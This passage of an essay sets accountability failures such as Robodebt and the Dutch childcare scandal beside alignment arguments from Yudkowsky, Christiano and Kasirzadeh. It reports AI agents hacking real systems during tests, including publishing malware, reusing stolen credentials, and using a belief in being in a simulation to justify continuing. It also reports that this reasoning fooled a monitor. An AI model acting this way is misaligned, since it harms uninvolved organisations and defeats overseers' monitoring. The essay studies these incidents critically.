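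Some remedies from the crashes would also help when nobody understands a system's plans. Volvo's brakes could respond to a person in the road whatever Uber's software was about to do, and the NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using automation in conditions it wasn't designed for. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) generalises from this kind of engineering, arguing that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and institutions, and can't be built into an AI model alone. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, which puts him closer to the pessimists than his criticism of technical safety research might suggest. But a fixed barrier such as Volvo's brakes works only against dangers its designers anticipated, and point 28 gives a reason to doubt that people could anticipate everything a much smarter system might do.

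Accident investigation also requires that someone survive to investigate. Uber restored its second operator and its emergency brakes after one person died. Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't consider any of the difficulties on his list impossible for human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he objects that a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to investigate it. If he is right, the practices that made flying and driving safer would have to be in place before such a failure, and Uber's record shows that a company may not adopt them until it is forced to.

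A more capable driving system would have recognised Herzberg and braked, but people also watch a reliable system less closely, so they are more likely to miss the errors it still makes.

The pessimists had considered human weakness. Point 20 of the list describes human operators as "fallible, breakable, and manipulable", and Yudkowsky had written separately about what an organisation would need in order to build AGI safely, in an essay that one commenter cites as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy*. Psychologists were publishing on complacency by the early 1990s, so ethics researchers did not discover inattention. Raji and Dobbe's contribution was to show that an organisation can make a working safety mechanism useless. Points 28 to 30 leave this out, and strictly they don't need it, because their argument is that even a perfect supervisor would fail. The finding matters more to anyone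 who hopes to catch dangerous behaviour early, while people can still understand it.

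## Harm for which nobody can be made to answer

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, but nobody stood trial for removing the second operator or switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. An accountability gap exists when a system does harm and the people affected cannot make anyone explain, stop or repair it. Such gaps matter to alignment because any plan to catch and correct an AI's errors depends on someone being obliged to correct them.

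### How responsibility disappears

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The first, which she called the problem of many hands, is that so many designers, managers and suppliers contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for the harm it does. The second is that people treat bugs as a natural hazard of software, so nobody has to answer for a particular one. The third is that officials can blame the computer for a decision they carried out themselves. The fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability in the licence for what it does.

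Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Each group involved could reasonably blame the others, because the programmers had made errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards found on earlier models, and the operators had got used to overriding frequent, cryptic error messages.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe operator fits this description only partly, since she was streaming a video. In two government scandals,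 officials treated the victims, who had even less control than an operator, as the wrongdoers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later whether the family qualified. In 2013, after news reports of benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang, politicians demanded a crackdown.

The Dutch tax authority scored each application with a risk model trained on past cases, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For several years the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory.

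The greatest financial damage came from a rule that did not depend on an algorithm. If parents could not document all their costs, or had not paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might owe the full €10,000. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an ordinary repayment plan.

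In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. He too recommended compensation but could not order it.

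Responsibility was also divided between the Ministry of Social Affairs, which oversaw the law, and the tax authority, under the Ministry of Finance, which carried it out. Officials could say that the courts agreed with them, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, five years after the 232 families lost their payments.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The state first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but has since recognised some 40,000 as victims. It is unclear how many of them the model singled out, so the case is better evidence about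 a harsh rule and weak correction of mistakes than about a biased algorithm.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme used no machine learning. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals. From 2015 the Department of Human Services divided each person's annual income by 26, treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported at the time. Unless they could disprove the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old, the department sent them a debt notice.

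Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She reports her income correctly. Averaging makes it look as though she earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she seems to have received $450 too much each fortnight and gets a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing. The method is accurate only for people whose income hardly varies, and people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to have such steady incomes.

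The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. The department's lawyers had also assumed that anyone with such a debt must have failed to report a change in income, which would justify a penalty. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called this "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group.

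Automation spread the error to far more people. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the department now sent that many notices in a week. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the government that succeeded the one responsible, counts more than 500,000 victims. A Federal Court judge put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

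Lawyers gave the first clear warning in November 2014, before the scheme began. They told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that Holmes found no evidence that this advice reached the department building the scheme.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal. A tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, but each decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the department did not appeal to a level where the rulings would have become public. When a woman challenged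 the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled her debt. A second woman's case led the department to concede that such debts were unlawful.

In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes describes public servants who went to great lengths to help ministers find savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) highlights her damning comments on two watchdogs, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

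The government took five years from the first legal warning to abandon averaging, and another six to agree, in September 2025, to pay victims a further A$475 million. In March 2026, more than a decade after the scheme began, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people referred by the Royal Commission.

### Known errors that nobody has to fix

Both governments could have stopped the harm without better technology. The Australian department could have asked employers for payslips, as its staff had done before, and the Dutch authority could have reclaimed only the €300. An error that is known and technically simple to correct can still persist for years if nobody with the power to correct it is required to do so.

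The claim fits Robodebt better than the Dutch case. In Australia, some officials knew the method was probably unlawful and kept quiet. In the Netherlands, many who saw the injustice had no power to end it, and many of the people who could have ended it thought the law required it. A duty to fix known errors would have helped less there, because the people under that duty didn't agree there was an error.

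This matters for alignment because much safety research aims to detect bad behaviour. A test might show that a model deceives its users, or a monitor might flag an agent that breaks into a server. Such a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the system and will be worse off if they don't. Otherwise it can be ignored, as Palmen's memo was.

These were mostly failures of government in which the computer played a minor part, and Robodebt's arithmetic would have been just as wrong on paper. But replacing staff with software increased the number of people harmed and removed the employees most likely to notice that a particular debt made no sense. In his response to the *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe also argues against calling harm "unintended" when it comes from a foreseeable malfunction. Robodebt's fault was more than foreseeable by 2017, because tribunal members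 were already explaining it to the Australian department in writing.

### The Medicare portal breach

A more recent Australian case tests the claim on an advanced AI system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

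OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

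The delay had three parts, with different causes. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently failed to detect what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The last nine days of delay occurred within the Australian government. Only the second part resembles Robodebt, and it lasted weeks rather than years.

The aftermath was also much faster. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. An official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, so they didn't suit an incident like this one. It recommended, among other things, that the government consider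 making AI incident reports mandatory, with a deadline.

It probably helped that the agent had breached a national government, which could summon the company's chief executive to explain. A small business would have had less influence and might never have found out that an AI agent had broken into its server.

The government still had trouble saying whether anyone had committed a crime. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked if OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually depend on a person's intent, and no person seems to have intended to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

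Nissenbaum would recognise that argument as blaming the computer. As a remedy, the review proposes a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be liable if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that an employee wanted the breach, but they would have to show what steps are reasonable, which is hard when developers are still finding out how the technology behaves.

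### What reporting laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

If the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI's deadline would have been 27 August under California's rule and 15 August under New York's. Its email of 10 September would have missed both. But California's law probably did not require a report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers, and the Medicare breach doesn't seem to have involved any of these. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it would have gone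 to officials in California, who had no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

Neither law would have shortened the first 54 days, because their deadlines run from discovery and nobody had yet discovered the incident. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and such a deadline may lead a company to search less thoroughly if it expects punishment for whatever it finds. Dobbe cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose account of system safety includes the law's effects on accident investigations and the free exchange of information. Australia's plan partly addresses this problem by threatening to penalize companies that don't allow independent checks of their models, as well as those that are slow to report.

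The state laws are meant to inform officials, so they do little for the people harmed. A member of the public injured by a model cannot sue under either law, though ordinary negligence law may still help.

### How often governance fails

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, and assigned each a primary failure. In 227 incidents (17%), that failure was a breach of rules or governance duties, as when Amazon kept children's voice recordings after parents had asked the company to delete them. The wider group of human, organisational and contextual failures accounted for 779 incidents (59%), and technical failures of the model for 196 (15%).

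These shares describe what journalists, courts and regulators reported, and scandals are easier to report than slow harm. The two people who classified the incidents also agreed only moderately on the type of failure. They disagreed most in a few areas, including whether to call a failure a governance breach or a violation of social norms, so the 17% is especially uncertain.

The method may also undercount accountability gaps, because it records only the failure closest to the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a reliability failure, although they note that the procedure did not require a person to confirm the alert before police responded. Robodebt would probably count as a faulty calculation under the same rule, and the figures would omit the years of ignored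 warnings.

The study also shows why victims often have no way to complain. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app or agreed to its terms, so they had no account to close or settings to change. Only the company, the school or the law could have protected them.

### Organisations in the pessimists' writing

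Yudkowsky's essay on organisations, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 and published in 2022, lists these requirements for a project:

- trustworthy command, so that the people in control understand the danger
- research closure, the ability to keep dangerous results secret
- strong operational security against theft and spying
- a credible commitment to the common good
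- an alignment mindset, meaning that staff look hard for ways their own precautions could fail
- enough money, computing power and talented people

Several of these would have helped in Australia. A department with trustworthy command would have acted on the 2014 legal advice, and one whose staff looked for flaws in their own plans might have tested income averaging on a student with a summer job. Yudkowsky complains in point 42 of the lethalities list that AI organisations have no real plan for survival. In point 43, he writes that key people in a surviving world would take responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans.

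In point 26, he also imagines a known danger that nobody removes. Researchers can read an AI's thoughts well enough to see that it is planning to kill people. One company refuses to run it, but a competitor destroys the world two years later. The cause here is competition rather than a hierarchy that ignores bad news, but in both cases knowing about the problem doesn't prevent the harm.

In his essay on adequacy, Yudkowsky wants the right people in charge, with secrecy to protect their work. Nissenbaum's work on accountability concerns what outsiders can do when those people are wrong, and outsiders need information to act. But a project that hides its results from spies also hides them from the ombudsman, and Robodebt's managers benefited from tribunal rulings that the public could not read. Independent inspectors with legal access and a duty of confidentiality might satisfy both aims, but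 they would need the power to stop a project, which the Dutch Ombudsman lacked.

Both the essay and the list leave out redress: how people who have been harmed get an explanation, a correction or compensation. Yudkowsky has a principled reason for this, since nobody would be left to compensate after a disaster that kills everyone. But redress can also help prevent harm, because an organisation that expects to pay for its errors has a reason to find them early. The Australian department stopped only when someone it had harmed took it to court. No court would remain to enforce liability for extinction, so it deters nobody, but liability for smaller incidents, such as the Medicare breach, can still change how a company behaves while its errors are survivable.

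### Correction as a separate problem

The accountability gap is an oversight failure, but it differs from the one the pessimists describe in points 28 to 30, where people cannot tell whether a plan is dangerous. In Robodebt people could tell, because the scheme divided an annual total by 26 fortnights, which a schoolchild could check. The failure is closer to point 26, and to a company releasing a model despite seeing warning signs in it.

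Given fortnightly pay records, more capable AI would easily have removed Robodebt's original error, but it would not have made a minister listen. Greater capability could help outsiders, such as a legal aid lawyer searching thousands of cases for the same mistake, and it helps developers search their own records if they choose to. It also makes delay more dangerous. The agent in June got into the portal in roughly an hour, and institutions took 92 days to tell the prime minister. A system able to do serious damage in an hour could do it long before the prime minister heard, even if everyone involved was honest.

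The pessimists had clearly considered bad organisations, including ones that know about a danger and proceed anyway. But their writing on the subject does not cover who outside the project can demand an explanation or order a halt, or what happens to managers who ignore a warning. Ethics researchers had been working on those questions since Nissenbaum's 1996 paper. These questions matter for survival as well as fairness, because a laboratory with untrustworthy leaders will not correct itself.

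## Whether these failures carry over to far more capable systems

Australia could end Robodebt and compensate its victims because the harm was limited and the country still had working courts. People may not be able to do the same with AI systems far more capable than today's. Some researchers think the failures of the past decade will continue and grow until people lose control of their societies. Yudkowsky thinks the worst problems will appear only in systems strong enough to kill everyone, so earlier failures are poor preparation for them. Some ethics researchers also doubt the connection, but their reason is that many AI products don't work.

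### Getting what we can measure

The best-known argument that these failures carry over to far more capable systems comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that a catastrophe will probably not resemble the stereotype of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers its makers.

He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would make society better is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so people get better at reaching measurable goals much faster than at reaching other goals. For example, a police force might become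 very good at reducing complaints, partly by suppressing them.

At first, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. But as the systems become more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs themselves, so they use trial and error for that too, which means pursuing another measurable goal. Christiano expects there may be no single moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. Any country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" is a small example of the early stage, since the company tried to repair its proxy and got new side effects.

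The weakest step is the one where people lose the ability to make repairs. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that this halfway state is unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI, they will use it to build better aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such things, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the period he described could look quite brief to an onlooker. He also said that in his median forecast, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

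Another post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, identifies an earlier assumption that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. That may be less true than it was in 2019. A chatbot can now help Bob think through his vote, which was hardly possible then, but its developers may still train it partly on whether he likes the answer.

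In the second part of his post, Christiano describes systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training could produce them by accident, because scoring well would help such a system gain influence. He thinks there is no sharp line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy. But he told Shulman that only failures of inner alignment should make people worry about an AI killing everyone. If he is right, the bad proxies that ethics researchers documented could lead to a society that nobody controls, but the deaths that Yudkowsky predicts would need an additional cause.

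### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect social harms directly to existential risk. She uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The *decisive* hypothesis is that AI causes one through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that AI causes one through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. She objects to the habit of treating social harms and existential risks as unrelated. One of her examples is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the concerns of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious".

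She argues that different AI systems cause local damage, which spreads through connected parts of society. The effects then amplify one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Her example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

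A simple model with invented numbers shows what the last step requires. Suppose AI does 4 points of new damage to society each year, on a scale where 100 means that society can no longer repair anything. Each year society repairs a fifth of the existing damage, but that amount is reduced by 1% for each point of damage. At 28 points it repairs 20% × 28 × 0.72, or about 4 points, so the damage stops growing. Repairs peak at 5 points a year, when the damage is at 50. If new damage rises to 6 points a year, repairs can't keep up and society eventually collapses. Even at 4 points a year, society collapses if a shock pushes the total above about 72.

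If society always repaired a fifth of the accumulated damage each year, harms that added 6 points a year would level off at 30 points. Whether small harms add up to a catastrophe therefore depends on whether they damage the institutions that repair them. Ethics researchers have documented some harms that do. Police forecasts can distort the records that would expose their errors. Robodebt removed the staff most likely to notice a wrong debt, though the courts still worked and ended the scheme.

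Kasirzadeh leaves it to later research to find where the threshold lies, and her case for irreversibility is thin. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it. The trigger in her scenario is also large enough to be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications.

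### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without a triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Once AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can grow without looking after people. Managers and officials who keep people involved anyway will lose out to competitors who don't.

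People could try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures spread between institutions. A company that earns more by replacing its workers can spend some of that money influencing the government and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

AI systems could cause harm together without any of them disobeying anyone. Suppose an AI correctly advises a company that replacing its staff would raise profits, and every other company gets the same correct advice. If they all follow it, the government may end up depending on a few AI companies for its revenue, although nobody asked for that. Großmann argues more generally that well-aligned systems can still form a harmful collective, so aligning each one separately may not be enough.

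The argument is weakest where it moves from people losing their jobs to people losing control. People would still have votes and property when the process began, and could tax AI companies or own shares in them. Aligned AI could warn them about what was happening and help them respond. If AI systems keep obeying their owners, a few people would more likely end up with most of the power, which would be terrible but different from humanity as a whole losing control. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to push the owners out of decisions too.

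Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People form opinions about a new technology, organise against it and fight over it, and he thinks any of these could slow or reverse the process. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account this leads governments to watch them more closely.

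The record so far partly supports Jedlička. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints, and a parliamentary inquiry helped bring down the Dutch government. But the Dutch parents waited years, and Jedlička himself expects that the anticipation of superhuman AI could cause severe social conflict before anyone builds it, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank.

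### The case for a break

Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI will be different starts with the limits on training. He says developers can't let a system attempt something lethal and correct it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones (point 10 of his list of lethalities). They also can't train it by repeating the task they need it for, stopping other people from building a dangerous AI, because anything powerful enough to do that is too expensive to attempt thousands of times (point 11).

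In point 12, he argues that a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, both in the world and in its own thinking. Problems that never appeared in the weaker system may therefore appear in the stronger one, and problems that developers had fixed may return. For example, an assistant may never have lied about its work only because it couldn't think of a convincing lie.

In point 13, Yudkowsky supposes that about half of the problems would first appear after deliberate deception of the developers does. Researchers could try to produce these later problems ahead of time in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still worked in the stronger system.

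Some problems may be impossible to reproduce safely. His example in point 14 is an AI that could overpower its makers and knows it. Researchers can stage a harmless imitation of that choice and train the system to choose well, but he expects this training to fail when the choice is real. He also thinks a rapid increase in capability could break many safeguards at once (point 15). His evidence is again human evolution. People's behaviour served reproduction well for a long period, and then contraception and much else came in a short burst.

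Point 15 is the most doubtful of these. Yudkowsky gives evolution great weight because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. But developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect what they produce and change the objective when it goes astray, although imperfectly. They also release many models of intermediate ability. Points 10 to 14 depend less on the speed of capability gains, since even slow gains eventually reach a level that nobody has tested safely.

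### Learning from harm with only one try

Fairness researchers usually learn from harm that has already happened many times. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital software by comparing thousands of patients' records, and the first repair removed most of it. That was a good result because patients could benefit at once and researchers could keep working on the rest.

The method needs many cases to compare, people who can study them, and a chance to try again. In point 3, Yudkowsky argues that the first misaligned system capable of killing everyone would leave none of these. Removing most of its dangerous behaviour would not be enough if the remainder was fatal. He acknowledges that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't confirm that the lessons apply.

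Whether weaker systems give enough warning depends on why a system misbehaves. An AI that causes harm by accident will do so at every level of capability, so people should see small accidents before large ones. An AI that seeks control and understands its situation has no reason to act until it expects to succeed, so there may be no smaller incidents first. The pessimists mostly fear the second kind of AI, while the hospital software, the police forecasts and the chatbots behaved more like the first.

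Even careless systems might not give a clear warning. Christiano points out that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to adopt a deeper solution. Their success with small failures would look like proof that the usual repairs work.

### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and three colleagues argue that deployed AI systems often don't work at all, and that critics skip this question and go straight to whether a system is ethical. The pessimists and their opponents in these debates also mostly assume that AI is good at what it does. The paper describes impossible tasks, such as recognising criminals from photographs of their faces, as well as engineering mistakes, failures after deployment, and exaggerated claims by sellers. Its proposed remedies include consumer protection and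 product liability law, which don't require a theory of alignment.

This differs from a specification failure because a system that succeeds at the wrong goal gets more dangerous as it improves, whereas one that fails at everything mostly wastes money and hurts the people who rely on it. The crime forecasts in Plainfield, which hardly ever matched a reported crime, fit Raji's description better than Yudkowsky's.

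Some cases fit both. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) discusses a model meant to identify people at risk of a stroke. Its data recorded who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received the billing code for a stroke, so the model largely picked out people who used a lot of health care. A doctor could fairly say the model didn't work, and an alignment researcher could say it worked well on a bad proxy. The doctor's description is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, and the researcher's explains why a better algorithm wouldn't help.

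Greater capability should reduce many engineering mistakes, but it can't help with impossible tasks. If a photograph contains no information about whether someone will commit a crime, a better model will only produce a more convincing wrong answer. Raji and her colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to many products on sale in 2026, but it no longer gives a general reason to doubt that AI could do serious harm by working well. In tests this year, Claude models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time and got into the systems of real organisations.

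### Systems that work for somebody else

Other ethics researchers think that a misstated objective is rarely the root of the problem. Pratyusha Kalluri, who later worked on the dialect study, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask how an AI system shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair. On this view, a landlord whose software turns away exactly the tenants he dislikes has no alignment problem, because the software does what he wants. The harm to the tenants comes from his aims, so software that captured those aims more accurately would make them worse off.

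This kind of harm probably carries over to more capable systems, because an obedient AI strengthens whoever controls it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect people to lose influence when institutions stop needing them, but they also suggest that the people in charge will lose control too.

The pessimists disagree with this view about whether anyone will control a superintelligent AI. It matters much less which company or government builds one if nobody can control it. If somebody can, solving the technical problem could give the owner enormous power over everyone else, and little in the lethalities list would help people resist. Evidence about today's systems is relevant to this disagreement when an AI does something that none of the people responsible for it wanted.

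### The Claude incidents

In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the first three.

The models were taking cybersecurity tests, in which they had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards on its public models. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but an error in an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

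Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking and wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of the researchers' reruns from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack.

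The most worrying behavior came from Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic took statements like this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after later experiments, in which researchers reran Mythos 5 from points during the attack and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.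 Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and *recklessness*, in which it pursues its task despite the risk of harm.

Großmann warns that people can call almost any bad result misalignment if they decide afterwards what they had intended. That concern is reasonable here because the prompts left the limits of the exercise unclear. But Anthropic also changed what the model could see and checked whether it acted accordingly, which is a fairer test than judging by the outcome alone.

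### What each account explains about the incidents

Sociotechnical harms research explains much of how this happened. As in the Uber crash, an organisation had switched off some safeguards and relied on another that didn't work. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The people harmed had no part in the tests and never agreed to the risk.

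The same research also gives reason to examine the company's earlier choices. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation the company had seen before, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. This fits Christiano's argument about measurable goals quite well, because employees could see usability immediately while the tests barely showed the danger.

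Differences between the models, not the set-up error, explain why Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence got stronger and why Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added signs that it lacked permission. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, so an accidental connection isn't necessary for this behaviour.

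The break-ins are hard to explain by power alone for a similar reason. Competition and a wish to please customers may explain why Anthropic released the more usable model, but the break-ins served nobody's interests, including the company's.

Point 10 of the lethalities list fits the case well. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that decides it is in one will usually be right. Mythos 5 used the belief that it was in a simulation as an excuse for reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly ones in which it operated mock websites or applications. Those actions did no harm in training, but similar reasoning later did harm on real systems. However, Anthropic couldn't establish that training had caused the behaviour, and the rate fell as training went on.

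Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. When the company later tested that monitor on the record of the attack, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the model's written reasoning was included, and about half when it was removed. A monitor that accepts a model's justifications can fail even if the model isn't deliberately deceiving anyone.

Other details fit the pessimists' account less well. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the models behaved like careless systems rather than ones waiting for a chance to take control. Mythos 5 did admit possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which hints at something closer to point 13. But serious misconduct appeared in systems that people could still study and correct, which is the kind of warning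 continuity would predict.

Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours, more monitoring and more training in when to stop. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Fairness researchers rely on this kind of repeated correction, and it seems to be working. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Researchers can't safely repeat the test on real organisations, so they don't yet know whether the improvement would hold there.

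## Why the pessimists gave this research little weight

Yudkowsky's argument that developers will get only one try is a reason to doubt that fairness research could solve his problem, but it doesn't justify leaving the research unread. The pessimists gave other reasons in a 2017 social media reply, in the lethalities list and on the website for their 2025 book.

The pessimists knew about the subject. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, begins with a section on near-term issues in AI. Its opening example is a bank whose lending algorithm turns down Black applicants even though the bank kept race out of the inputs, perhaps because the algorithm uses applicants' addresses. Fairness researchers later measured this kind of proxy discrimination, but the chapter described it four years before the first FAccT conference.

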